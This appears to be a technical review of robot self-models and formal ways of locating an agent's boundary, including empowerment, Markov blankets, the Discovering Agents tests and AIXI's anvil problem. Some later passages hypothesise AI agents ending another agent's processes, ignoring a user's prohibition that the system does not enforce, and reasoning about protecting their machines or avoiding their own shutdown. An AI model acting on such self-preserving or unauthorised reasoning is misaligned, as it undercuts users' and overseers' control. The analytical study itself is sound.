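*X*′ = *T*⁻¹*X*

The network then had to learn only how the other two joints changed the arm's shape. For each of 64 points along a line of sight from the camera, it predicted a density, *σ*, which is above zero where the arm occupies space, and a visibility, *α*, which is zero where another part of the arm blocks the view. The brightness of each pixel in the predicted image was the sum of the products:

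pixel = Σₖ *σ*ₖ *α*ₖ

Training adjusted the network until these predicted images matched the arm's real outline. The team collected 12,000 images and set aside 2,000 for testing. On the test images, the network's predictions were closer to the real outline than the training image with the most similar joint angles.

With the finished model, the arm traced a spiral in the air and moved around obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied. To find the joint angles for a target, the program adjusted the angles step by step until the average position of the points the model assigned to the hand reached the target.

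The researchers gave the program the directions in which the first two joints turn, and aimed the camera at the point where their axes meet. The method therefore relied on some prior knowledge of how the robot's joints are arranged, although the paper presents it as needing none. The researchers had also painted the arms black and blue and put them in front of a plain background, which made the body easy to find. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that they measured accuracy only on flat images. A self-model could place part of the arm too close to the camera or too far away and still produce nearly the right outline.

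Later models have improved the images. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) draws a robot as a cloud of small, soft blobs that move with eight learned "neural bones". The model reproduced a simulated robot well from new angles, but it was imprecise in drawing the end effector, the hand or tool at the end of the arm, which most needs to be in the right place. The test postures also involved only small joint movements, and larger ones made an accurate model harder to obtain.

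In *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (October 2026), Chen and Tan addressed the problem that a self-model can produce a good picture of a robot without predicting its movement accurately. They used images to learn what the robot looks like and which parts move together as rigid pieces, then used a few measured hand positions to calculate where each joint's axis lies, in real units of length. This gave explicit equations, like those for the two-joint arm, that remain usable beyond the range of movements in the training data. On a real six-joint arm, the median error in the hand's position was 6.4 millimeters, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated version of the standard model. The arm still used external markers for feedback when reaching, so the reaching test does not show how well it would do with the self-model alone.

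All these cameras were outside the robot. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), which *npj Robotics* published in 2025, describes a robot with 12 degrees of freedom that learned from a single first-person camera. The robot started without any information about its shape, joints or task, and used what it learned for basic locomotion.

A camera mounted on a robot mostly shows the surroundings, which shift in view as the robot moves. The robot can learn from these shifts how a command will move its body through space, even if it never sees its own legs. But the same command produces a different movement on ice than on carpet, so this self-model partly reflects the floor it was learned on, and its predictions may be inaccurate on a different floor.

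### How far each point moves

A robot that wants to move its hand slightly to the left needs to know which command will do that. The answer comes from the Jacobian, a table of numbers that gives how far something moves for each small change in each command. For the two-joint arm, the Jacobian of the hand is:

| | Per radian of shoulder movement | Per radian of elbow movement |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in *x*** | −*L*₁ sin *θ*₁ − *L*₂ sin(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂) | −*L*₂ sin(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂) |
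| **Change in *y*** | *L*₁ cos *θ*₁ + *L*₂ cos(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂) | *L*₂ cos(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂) |

Suppose the upper arm is 0.3 meters long and points along the *x* axis, and the forearm is 0.2 meters long and bends at a right angle. Then *θ*₁ is 0, *θ*₂ is 90 degrees, and the four numbers are −0.2 and −0.2 in the top row and 0.3 and 0 in the bottom row. If the shoulder turns by 0.01 radians and the elbow by 0.02, the hand moves by:

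δ*x* = (−0.2 × 0.01) + (−0.2 × 0.02) = −0.006 meters

δ*y* = (0.3 × 0.01) + (0 × 0.02) = 0.003 meters

The robot can also solve the equations for the joint rotations that produce a given hand movement. To move the hand 3 millimeters along *y* without moving it along *x*, it should turn the shoulder by 0.01 radians and the elbow by −0.01.

Every point on the body has its own Jacobian. At the elbow, the column for elbow movement is all zeros, because bending the elbow moves the forearm but not the elbow itself. For a cup on the table that the robot isn't touching, the whole Jacobian is zero. A map of Jacobians across a scene therefore shows part of the control boundary, which can extend past the body to include a cup in the robot's grip.

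Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, trained a neural network to produce such a map from one image. An earlier version of the work called the maps Neural Jacobian Fields. For any point **x** in an image **I**, the network estimates **J**, which relates a small change in the commands, δ**u**, to the movement of that point:

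δ**x** = **J**(**x**, **I**) δ**u**

To collect training data, 12 cameras filmed each robot for two to three hours. The robot carried out a random command, waited until it stopped moving, and then carried out a slightly different one. Standard software measured how each pixel had moved between the two images. During training, the network received an image from one camera and predicted how the robot would look and move from another camera's viewpoint. It learned only from the differences between its predictions and the measurements. Nobody labeled the robot's parts or told the network which motor moved which finger.

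After training, the robot needed a single camera. A controller compared where the points on the robot were with where they should be, used the Jacobians to find a suitable command, and repeated this about 12 times a second. The same method worked on four very different machines:

- A rigid hand with 16 joints closed into a fist, with errors below 3 degrees per joint and 4 millimeters per fingertip.
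- A cheap arm with loose joints drew shapes in the air that were not in its training data, with an average error below 6 millimeters.
- A soft, wrist-like platform carried out twisting and bending movements.
- A soft hand driven by air pressure, mounted on a conventional arm, took a tool out of a glass and pushed an apple with it.

For the rigid hand, the researchers could also calculate the correct Jacobians from its design. The learned Jacobians pointed in nearly the same directions, differing by 7 degrees on average.

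People chose a safe range for every motor before the random movements began, so the experiments did not test whether a robot can discover which commands would damage it. The method also assumes that the robot moves slowly and settles after each command, so it does not cover throwing, jumping or other movements that depend on momentum. According to MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself*, engineers have to repeat the training for each new robot.

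### Recovering from damage

Damage makes an accurate self-model wrong. When Bongard and his colleagues removed the lower part of one of their robot's legs, leaving a stump 9.7 centimeters long, the robot resumed its cycle of modeling and testing, starting from its best model so far. In 30 runs, it estimated the length of the damaged leg with an average error of 2.2 centimeters, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for the versions that moved at random. The robot then designed a new walk to suit its shorter leg.

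The program also had help after the damage. It kept the arrangement of limbs fixed and changed only their sizes, which limited the search to the right kind of fault from the start. It could not have discovered that a leg had been reattached at a different angle.

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues also wanted their arm to identify what had gone wrong. In one test, they unplugged a motor's data cable, so that its joint stayed at 90 degrees. In another, they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. Each change made the arm's real shape differ from the prediction by much more than usual, which the program used to detect that something had happened.

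The program then searched for the joint angles that best fit the shape the cameras recorded, and compared them with the angles the robot had commanded. With the motor unplugged, the search returned about 90 degrees for that joint whatever the command, so the program reported a broken motor. With the stick attached, the angles matched the commands, so the program identified a change in the body's shape. The diagnosis required one three-dimensional observation, and updating the self-model required about 50 new examples and 8 minutes of training.

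The researchers did not test a broken motor and a changed shape together. The backward search could fail in that case because it uses the old model of the body to infer the joint angles. If the shape has also changed, incorrect angles might fit the image best.

Hu and his colleagues replaced a straight part of their robot arm with a bent one, and retrained the self-model with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new images. Kwiatkowski and Lipson ran a similar test in 2019, using a part that extended the gripper and changed its angle, and their arm went back to moving objects with little loss of performance. In all these experiments, researchers made one sudden change and then gave the robot time and space to move at random. A robot that breaks a leg on a staircase may not have the time or space to do this.

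A robot can sometimes recover from damage without diagnosing it. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues prepared a six-legged robot for damage by giving it a map of thousands of ways to walk. The map included the expected speed of each walk, based on a simulation of the undamaged robot. Some walks used all six legs equally, while others put little weight on one or more legs.

When the robot was damaged, it tried a walk that looked promising on the map and measured its real speed. The program then corrected its expectations for that walk and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones:

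expected speed = speed in simulation + correction from similar walks already tried

If a walk that relied heavily on the left front leg failed, the program lowered its speed estimates for other walks that relied on that leg, and the robot soon tried a different type. The program favored walks with high estimated speeds, but also gave some weight to those whose estimates were uncertain. In tests with five kinds of leg damage, the robot found a walk that worked in less than two minutes.

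This robot never learned which leg was broken. That made its recovery fast, and it did not need an engineer to anticipate each fault. But it learned only how well it could walk. A robot that has to fit through a narrow gap after an accident needs to know its new shape, which the map does not contain.

### Tools as part of the arm

The plastic stick on the end of the arm stood in for both a tool and damage. Each changes the region of space that moves with the hand, so the arm's self-model does not distinguish between them. After retraining, the self-model included the stick.

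A robot may need to learn very little to account for a tool. If the two-joint arm holds a 10-centimeter screwdriver in line with its forearm, *L*₂ grows from 0.2 to 0.3 meters and nothing else in the equations changes. A robot with explicit equations could estimate that one number from a few observations. A neural network has no single parameter for forearm length, which is one reason the arm with the stick needed dozens of new examples.

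People quickly adjust their sense of their own body, and can be misled about it. Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026), in *Building a robotic self*, discuss the rubber hand illusion, in which a person sees someone stroke a rubber hand while feeling strokes on their own hidden hand. If the strokes match in timing and the rubber hand lies in a plausible position, the person temporarily begins to feel that the rubber hand belongs to them.

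A robot's self-model should also include a tool only while the robot is holding it. The researchers fixed the stick in place, so the experiment didn't test two things that make real tools difficult, which are that they slip in the hand and that the robot puts them down. A robot that retrains a single network each time would have to relearn its bare hand whenever it let go. It could instead store one model for each tool and switch between them, if it could reliably tell what it was holding.

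### Has the body changed, or the world?

A robot detects damage through errors in its predictions, but a prediction can also fail because somebody pushed the arm, the floor is wet, or the camera has moved. If a person bumps the tripod of a fixed camera, every part of the robot appears in the wrong place, although its body is unchanged.

The comparator model, a related theory from psychology, describes how people tell their own movements from those that others cause. Butz and colleagues use it as a starting point for robots. In this model, the brain predicts the effects of each movement it initiates. If the prediction matches what the person then perceives, they are more likely to feel that they caused those effects. A mismatch could have many causes, and the model does not specify which.

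*Building a robotic self* models the body, *b*, and the rest of the world, *w*, as one hidden state, *x* = {*w*, *b*}. The robot receives only observations that depend on both. Butz and colleagues propose that the distinction between agent and environment will emerge as the robot learns, partly because the effects of its actions on its own body are the easiest to predict. The robot also has to infer which features of the situation are currently relevant, which they call the hardest open problem and leave to future work.

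Most existing robots don't have to work out whether a failed movement is due to their own body or to something in the environment, because their programmers have decided in advance. Two arms from Lipson's laboratory were programmed with opposite answers. When one joint of the five-camera arm kept failing to follow its commands, the program classified the motor as broken. When a joint of the one-camera arm failed to come within half a degree of its target in one second, the program treated this as a collision and stopped moving the arm in that direction. A clamp on the first arm would therefore have registered as a broken motor, and a weak motor in the second as an obstacle.

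A robot could distinguish these explanations in the same way that Bongard's robot chose between rival models of its body, by making a movement for which they predict different results. Suppose a joint stops 20 degrees short of its target, and the robot considers a failing motor and an obstacle equally likely. If it repeats the movement in the same place, the joint will probably stop again in either case, so the robot learns almost nothing. It should first move the whole arm to an empty part of the room. Suppose that a failing motor would then stall again with probability 0.9, and a healthy one with probability 0.1. If the joint stalls, the probability of a failing motor rises to:

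(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

This test works because an obstacle stays where it is when the robot moves away. It is less useful when the cause is present wherever the robot goes, such as a slippery floor throughout a building or a heavy object stuck to its hand.

A robot can sometimes correct an error without finding its cause. Li and colleagues glued a wooden rod to their soft platform and hung 350 grams of weights from it, which made the platform tilt visibly even at rest. The controller had not been trained with the weights, but it still completed the planned rotation to within 7.3 millimeters of the target because it used camera feedback to keep adjusting its commands.

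The cause of a surprise matters more when the robot has to decide whether to retrain. If it never updates its self-model, it will keep planning with a leg it has lost. But if it updates after every surprise, a person who leans on its arm for a minute could teach it that the arm is permanently bent. The humanoid in the 2026 study of self-other distinction learned a distorted body in a similar way when some of its training images showed somebody else.

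### Contact, soft bodies and wear

Most of these self-models describe geometry but not force. If a robot tries to move its hand to a point one centimeter below a table's surface, a geometric self-model predicts that the hand will end up inside the table. The real hand stops at the surface while the motors push harder, and the robot may break the table or its own wrist. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a robot has to sense contact to handle objects skillfully, and suggest adding touch sensors to their method.

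Cameras also miss contact when it happens out of view. When a legged robot straightens one leg, its body rises if the foot is on the ground, but only the foot moves if the foot is in the air. If the image does not show whether the foot is touching the ground, the robot cannot predict the result of the command from the image alone.

Soft robots pose a different problem. The joint angles of a rigid arm determine its whole shape, so a network can predict the shape from those angles alone, but a soft body can bend anywhere. In an earlier version of their study, *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (2024), Li and colleagues noted that a model can learn to predict the pose of their soft platform from its motor readings, but that this relation breaks down when an outside force bends the platform. The force changes the body's shape while the motors stay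 in the same positions. Their method avoids this problem by using an image of the current shape, but it needs a clear view.

Soft materials also weaken with repeated use, and the gears of rigid robots loosen. The damage experiments tested sudden changes, which produce a large jump in prediction error. Wear raises the error slightly each week, so it may never trigger an alarm that compares today's error with last week's. A robot that retrained continually could keep up with the wear, but the people who should replace the part might then not notice the problem.

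A robot with a model of its whole body's shape may still hit itself. The network in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* returns one signed distance for the whole body, without identifying which part a point belongs to. If a planned posture puts the hand through the forearm, the points where they overlap are classed as inside the body, like any other interior points. The training data cannot correct this, because a real arm never passes through itself. To detect such overlaps, a planner would need a separate shape for each part.

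## Finding an agent's boundary from statistics and experiments

Engineers had already decided which of the signals in the robots described so far were motor commands and which were sensor readings, so each robot only had to learn what its commands moved. An observer with an unlabeled record of every changing quantity in a room has the harder task of finding out whether the room contains an agent and, if it does, which quantities belong to that agent.

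Three proposals for finding an agent's boundary rely on measurement. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what it later senses. A Markov blanket statistically separates a system's inside from its outside. *Discovering Agents* proposes experiments that change the effects of a system's actions and test whether its behavior changes in response.

### How much an agent's actions can change

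Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, in which an agent sends a message by choosing an action and receives it again through its sensors. Empowerment is the maximum information that the actions, *A*, can carry to a later sensor reading, *S*:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*H*(*S*) is the entropy of the reading, which measures how uncertain the reading is in advance. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible readings, where *p* is the probability of each. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of one bit. *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all the probability distributions from which the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment describes what the agent could do rather than what it usually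 does.

Suppose an agent can press a left or right button, and its sensor shows a red or green light. In all three cases below, the agent does best by pressing each button half the time.

| What the buttons do | *H*(*S*) | *H*(*S* given *A*) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left always gives red, right always gives green | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| The same, but one light in ten comes out wrong | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
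| Nothing; the light changes at random | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The 0.47 is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9. An error rate of one in ten reduces the agent's empowerment by almost half, because the agent cannot tell which lights are wrong.

The same calculation works for sequences of actions. If there is no noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe an agent in a maze of 10 by 10 squares. At each step, it can move one square in any direction or stay where it is. Over five steps, its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the most cramped positions, where it could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the most open, where it could reach 46.

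The probabilities have to come from actions that somebody sets deliberately. If a person turns on a lamp every evening, the switch correlates perfectly with the darkness outside but does not cause it. Robots that test for temporal contingency avoid mistaking such correlations for causation by moving at random.

Empowerment can measure how much an agent controls each object in a room, but only once someone has drawn a boundary between agent and world by specifying which variables are the agent's actions and which are its sensor readings. An observer could then calculate empowerment separately for each object, and might find 1 bit for a lamp, 0.53 for a door that sticks, and 0 for a clock. These values would give a graded version of the control boundary. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment requires a clear interface between agent and world, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical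 Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of that interface.

The choice of sensors can change the result completely. Salge and colleagues give an example in which an agent can push a box around a grid. If its sensors report the box's position, its empowerment is highest near the box. If they report only the agent's own position, its empowerment is the same everywhere, even though it can still push the box.

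Testing many possible interfaces and keeping the one with the highest empowerment would not avoid the choice. Salge and colleagues discuss another case, in which an agent senses every action it has taken. Each sequence of actions then produces a different reading, so empowerment reaches its maximum wherever the agent is. The search would therefore favor an agent that senses its own past actions over one that affects anything else.

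### Separating inside from outside by statistics

A Markov blanket does not require anyone to label actions in advance. The idea comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. If *μ* stands for the variables inside a system and *η* for those outside, then the variables *b* form a Markov blanket between them when:

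*p*(*μ*, *η* | *b*) = *p*(*μ* | *b*) *p*(*η* | *b*)

Once an observer knows *b*, in other words, learning about the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. Consider a heating system that responds to the weather:

outdoor temperature → thermometer → controller → heater → room temperature

The thermometer and the heater form the controller's blanket. An observer who knows that the thermometer reads 5 degrees and the heater is on learns nothing more about the controller from the temperature outdoors or in the room.

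In general, a variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (those it has arrows to), and the other parents of its children. If a person can also turn on the heater with a wall switch, the switch joins the controller's blanket. This is because someone who sees that the heater is on has less reason to think the controller called for heat after learning that a person pressed the switch.

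The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets central to the free energy principle, which holds that anything that keeps itself in a steady state can be described as inferring the causes of what it senses. Friston uses the blanket to define what the theory counts as a "thing". He divides the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not directly influence, and active states, which the outside does not directly influence.

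In a 2013 paper, *Life as We Know It*, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles. The program recorded which particles affected each other electrochemically and labeled the eight most densely connected ones "internal". It then found their blanket by tracing their parents, their children and their children's other parents. In a picture of the soup, the blanket surrounded the internal particles like a cell membrane. Nobody had specified a membrane in advance, so the program appeared to have discovered a boundary from data alone.

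Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. The forces in the simulation worked only at short range and the particles were close together, so the particles connected to the internal ones were, unsurprisingly, also the ones around them. The program also ignored the Newtonian forces between particles, for no stated reason.

Their most serious objection is that a blanket exists only relative to a choice of what is inside. In the heating system, an observer could instead choose the thermometer as the inside. Its blanket would then be the outdoor temperature and the controller, and the equation would still hold. Nothing in the network favors one choice over the other.

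The blanket also depends on which variables the network includes. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine make the leg kick. The patient's brain can also activate those neurons. If the brain's command is the inside, the neurons are its child and the hammer is another parent of that child, so the doctor's hammer belongs to the patient's blanket. If the network also includes the stretched tendon between the hammer and the neurons, the tendon replaces the hammer in the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that Pearl's blankets are features of a scientist's model, and that treating them as physical boundaries requires assumptions that the mathematics does not provide.

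Ramstead (2021) replies in *The empire strikes back* that Pearl and Friston use the same mathematical object in two settings, one static and one that changes over time. Ramstead also argues that the theory never required blankets to be physically real. Scientists propose models of where a system's boundary lies, test them against data, and improve them.

This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it implies that nobody can find a boundary without first specifying what to look for, because data can only favor one model over others already proposed. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), a commentary on the dispute, likewise places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". It adds that anyone who wants to work out the consequences of their own actions needs a representation of their own boundary.

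Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found problems in the theory's mathematics. Some papers on the theory had defined a blanket by influence, so that inside and outside never affect each other directly, while others had defined it by statistics, as in the equation above. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other.

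The influence and statistical definitions of a blanket can give different answers. Suppose two people who never meet read the same noticeboard every day. Neither influences the other, but both remember yesterday's notice, so their memories are related in a way that today's notice does not explain. The noticeboard is therefore a blanket between them under the influence definition, but not under the statistical definition applied to today's states.

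Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the 2013 argument that the inside of such a system appears to infer what is outside. They left open whether someone could repair the argument.

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and Parr accepted that the two definitions are generally independent and that early papers had left an assumption unstated. They limited the principle to systems that satisfy both definitions and in which no variable responds to all the others, and they denied that the counterexamples refuted this restricted version. They also wrote that the theory defines a thing "stipulatively" by its blanket. An observer who uses the restricted version must therefore check both conditions and still choose which variables count as inside.

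Loosening the definition creates the opposite problem. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) reports work on "soft" blankets, which let some influence leak through, as measured by an index that is zero for a strict blanket. As a system gains variables, the probability that it contains a soft blanket approaches 1. If nearly every large system has one, finding one is very weak evidence of an agent.

### Changing what actions do

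*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies agents by their decisions rather than their boundaries. A system counts as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change its behavior. A rock blocking a pipe fails this test because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and can step left or right. It lands where it meant to with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse steps right, it finds the cheese with probability:

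(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

Stepping left gives 0.30. The experimenters then make the ice so slippery that the mouse lands where it meant to only a quarter of the time. The two figures swap, so the mouse should start stepping left once it has learned this. The change has to last for many trials because a mouse cannot adapt to a single unexpected slip.

A household thermostat turns on the heater when the room is cold. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps turning it on and the room gets colder, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. Now imagine a thermostat that learns by trial and error and scores a point for every hour in which the room is within a degree of 20. An experimenter can test it in four steps, restoring the original setup after each one:

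1. **Reverse the heater**, so that "on" cools the room. The thermostat eventually reverses its rule for when to turn it on, so the rule depends on what the switch does.
2. **Move the target** from 20 to 16 degrees. The rule changes again, so it also depends on how the thermostat scores points.
3. **Award the same score at every temperature, then reverse the heater.** The rule now stays the same. The temperature mattered only because it affected the score.
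4. **Disconnect the switch from the heater, then move the target.** Again the rule stays the same, which shows that it changed in step 2 because the switch could affect the score.

From these results, Kenton and colleagues' method labels the switch setting as a decision and the score as the goal of that decision. They prove that the method gives the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that every agent chooses its best available option and that the experimenter can alter how each variable responds to the others. Such experiments are hard to run on a person or a company, but much easier in a software simulation.

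If the experiment includes the ordinary thermostat's designers, the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, because the designers would have built the device differently had they known it would control a cooler. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally count the training of a reinforcement learning program as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces. A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its model may no longer be learning, but if it reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it can stop using the command. The result would depend on whether the experimenter gave it a way to find out about the change.

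The choice of variables matters even more. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether that thermometer gives correct readings:

| Variables in the model | Labeled a decision | Labeled a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

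The second row looks strange because a thermometer doesn't make decisions. If people measured temperature on a different scale, the designer would have produced a different thermometer, and when the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer itself appears to adapt.

Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model is. Some learning programs have one part that estimates how good each action is and another that picks the action with the highest estimate. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains one. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on the frame. Their experiments give a factual answer about a set of variables, but someone has to choose that set first. Abel and colleagues later argued that agency in general depends on the frame.

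### A tool in the hand

Suppose a robot arm holds a screwdriver against a screw, and a camera shows whether the screw has turned. Without the screwdriver, the arm cannot turn the screw, so its empowerment over the screw is 0 bits. With the screwdriver, it can turn the screw or leave it alone, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues introduce empowerment with a similar case, asking why people prefer to own a corkscrew even when they have no bottle to open. The extra bit shows that the tool is useful to the arm, but not whether the tool is part of its body, because a better motor in the wrist could add just as much.

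A Markov blanket can place a tool inside or outside an agent's boundary, depending on which variables are counted as inside. In the chain controller → hand → screwdriver → screw, if the inside is the controller alone, the blanket is the hand and the screwdriver is outside. If the inside is the controller and the hand, the blanket is the screwdriver. If the inside also includes the screwdriver, the blanket is the screw.

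Kenton and colleagues' test gives a clearer answer. If an experimenter fits a mechanism that makes the screwdriver turn the wrong way, a controller that can learn will change its commands, but the screwdriver will not adapt. The test therefore locates the decision in the controller and treats the screwdriver as a means. It would treat the robot's own hand the same way, so it identifies which part decides but does not distinguish the robot's body from its tools.

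### Two agents on one computer

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, share a computer and can both edit a settings file with one yes-or-no option. An observer can calculate A's empowerment by treating B as part of the environment and averaging over what B does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) does this for a person who shares a space with a robot. If B reverses A's choice one time in ten, A's empowerment over the file is 0.53 bits. If B always resets the option to "yes", A's empowerment is 0, even though A's abilities and permissions are the same in both cases. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to agents that interact.

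Empowerment can also measure how much A depends on its harness. While the harness is running, three free yes-or-no choices give A eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits of empowerment. Once the harness stops, A can do nothing and its empowerment drops to 0, a condition that Salge and colleagues equate with an agent's death. A could not discover this drop by experiment, since it would have to stop the harness to measure the second value. It would need a model of what happens when a harness stops, or a record of this happening to another agent.

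If A's harness writes directly to the settings file, the blanket around the harness includes the file. It also includes B's command to change the file, because the command, like the harness, directly affects the file. Both agents need electricity to run, but the supply can fall outside the blanket because it affects the harness only through the hardware, so an agent that protected only its blanket could cut off its own power.

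Kenton and colleagues' method can separate A from B if they have different goals, but it can merge them into one agent if both work for the same score, such as the number of software tests passed. Kenton and colleagues found this problem in a model of a person and a robot with a shared goal, and left it to future work. If A relied on the merged result, it could mistake B's processes for its own and end them.

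None of the three methods reliably reveals what A is authorized to do. If the user forbids A to edit B's log but the operating system still allows it, the rule alone changes neither A's empowerment nor its Markov blanket. Kenton and colleagues' experiments could detect the rule only if A's behavior already depended on it, so they couldn't distinguish an agent that ignored the rule from one that had never received it.

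## Agents that are part of the world they model

A coding agent cannot test what happens when its own harness stops, so it needs a model of the world that includes itself. AIXI, the best-known mathematical ideal of a learning agent, has no such model. Its models can describe a computer in any detail, but they always treat AIXI's own choices as coming from outside the world being modeled.

### How AIXI chooses an action

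The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which contains an observation and a reward. It starts with no information about its environment, so it considers every program that could be producing its percepts. Each program reads the actions so far and outputs the next percept. AIXI favors simple explanations by giving each program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is the program's length in bits, so a 20-bit program counts eight times as much as a 23-bit one.

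The weight of a series of percepts is the total weight of the programs that would produce it:

*ξ*(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = Σ 2⁻ˡ, over all programs that turn *a*₁…*a*ₘ into *e*₁…*e*ₘ

AIXI uses these weights to plan from the current step, *t*, to a final step, *m*:

*a*ₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₘ) *ξ*(*e*₁…*e*ₘ | *a*₁…*a*ₘ)

Each "max" picks the best action at one step, and the Σ after it sums over the percepts that could follow. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. It then receives a percept and repeats the calculation, excluding any program that would have output a different one.

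No computer could run this calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and some never produce their next output. A computable variant, AIXItl, limits the programs' length and running time.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but whose mind can't be rewritten by anything in the game. The programs in AIXI's formula represent the game, and the maximums represent the player. As under Sutton and Barto's rule, only the agent's choices are on its side of the boundary. The computer that makes those choices is therefore part of the environment, but nothing in the formula connects the computer to the choices.

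### The anvil problem

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out what could go wrong if someone built such an agent. In a remark that *Anvil Problem* quotes, he predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". The argument has five steps:

1. Every hypothesis that AIXI considers is a program that receives actions and returns percepts.
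2. The rule that chooses the actions is in none of these programs. It consists of the maximums in the formula, which continue until the final step.
3. AIXI therefore has no hypothesis in which an event in the world changes or destroys that rule. A program can simulate an anvil smashing a computer, but the blow changes only the percepts that follow.
4. When AIXI estimates the value of dropping an anvil on its own computer, it assumes that it will go on choosing the best actions afterward.
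5. A real machine would stop choosing. AIXI may therefore overestimate the value of dropping the anvil, and do it.

The fifth step gives a possibility rather than a certainty. Suppose AIXI has been earning 0.5 per step and three programs fit its experience. They all predict that it will keep earning 0.5 if it leaves the anvil alone, but they disagree about what happens if the anvil falls:

| Program length | Relative weight | Predicted reward per step after the anvil falls |
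|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 8 | 0.5 |
| 22 bits | 2 | 0 |
| 23 bits | 1 | 1 |

The expected reward after dropping the anvil is:

(8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 11 = 0.45

The expected reward is less than 0.5, so AIXI leaves the anvil alone. If the pessimistic program were 25 bits long, its relative weight would be only 0.25, the expected reward would rise to 0.54, and AIXI would drop the anvil. The argument shows that AIXI's hypotheses leave out an important fact about machines, but not that this omission always leads to disaster.

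Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, attributes the omission to AIXI's hypotheses, which all concern the agent's own inputs and what might cause them. Bensinger instead wants hypotheses about an objective world that may or may not contain the agent. Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, splits the task in two: an agent has to use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes it, and then learn how to achieve complex goals in that universe. By contrast, AIXI's programs compute the agent's percepts but not the agent itself.

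### Learning from damage that is not fatal

Perhaps AIXI could learn from experience not to drop an anvil on itself. *The Problem with AIXI* discusses Hutter's suggestion that a person watch AIXI and press a button to reward good decisions. That person could lower the reward as soon as AIXI began to lift the anvil, since punishment would come too late once the anvil had landed.

Such training might keep AIXI away from anvils, but AIXI would be learning how its trainer behaves, not that its own choices depend on a computer. If it expected the trainer to be asleep, it might no longer predict a penalty, although the anvil would be just as dangerous.

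AIXI could also learn from damage it survives. One reader of Bensinger's post imagined an agent running on machines in several places. When someone destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act there. The simplest program that fits this experience would probably predict that losing the last machine ends all sight and action. Another reader objected that losing sight of a place does not in itself lower the agent's reward. That is true, but an agent that had been earning rewards through each machine would have a reason to protect them all.

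An agent might learn about its own death from the deaths of other agents. A third reader proposed connecting several AIXItl agents so that each receives the others' percepts, then dropping an anvil on one. The rest would receive garbage from the crushed agent and might infer that the same would happen to them if an anvil hit them. A fourth reader thought this would teach them nothing about death, because their own percepts would continue and the garbage would be just another input.

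Each of these readers is partly right. A short program that treats all the machines alike would predict that a blow to a survivor's computer cuts off that survivor's percepts too. That prediction might be enough to make the survivor avoid anvils. But the program would still assume that the survivor keeps choosing actions, so it would miss damage that corrupts the choices and leaves the percepts intact.

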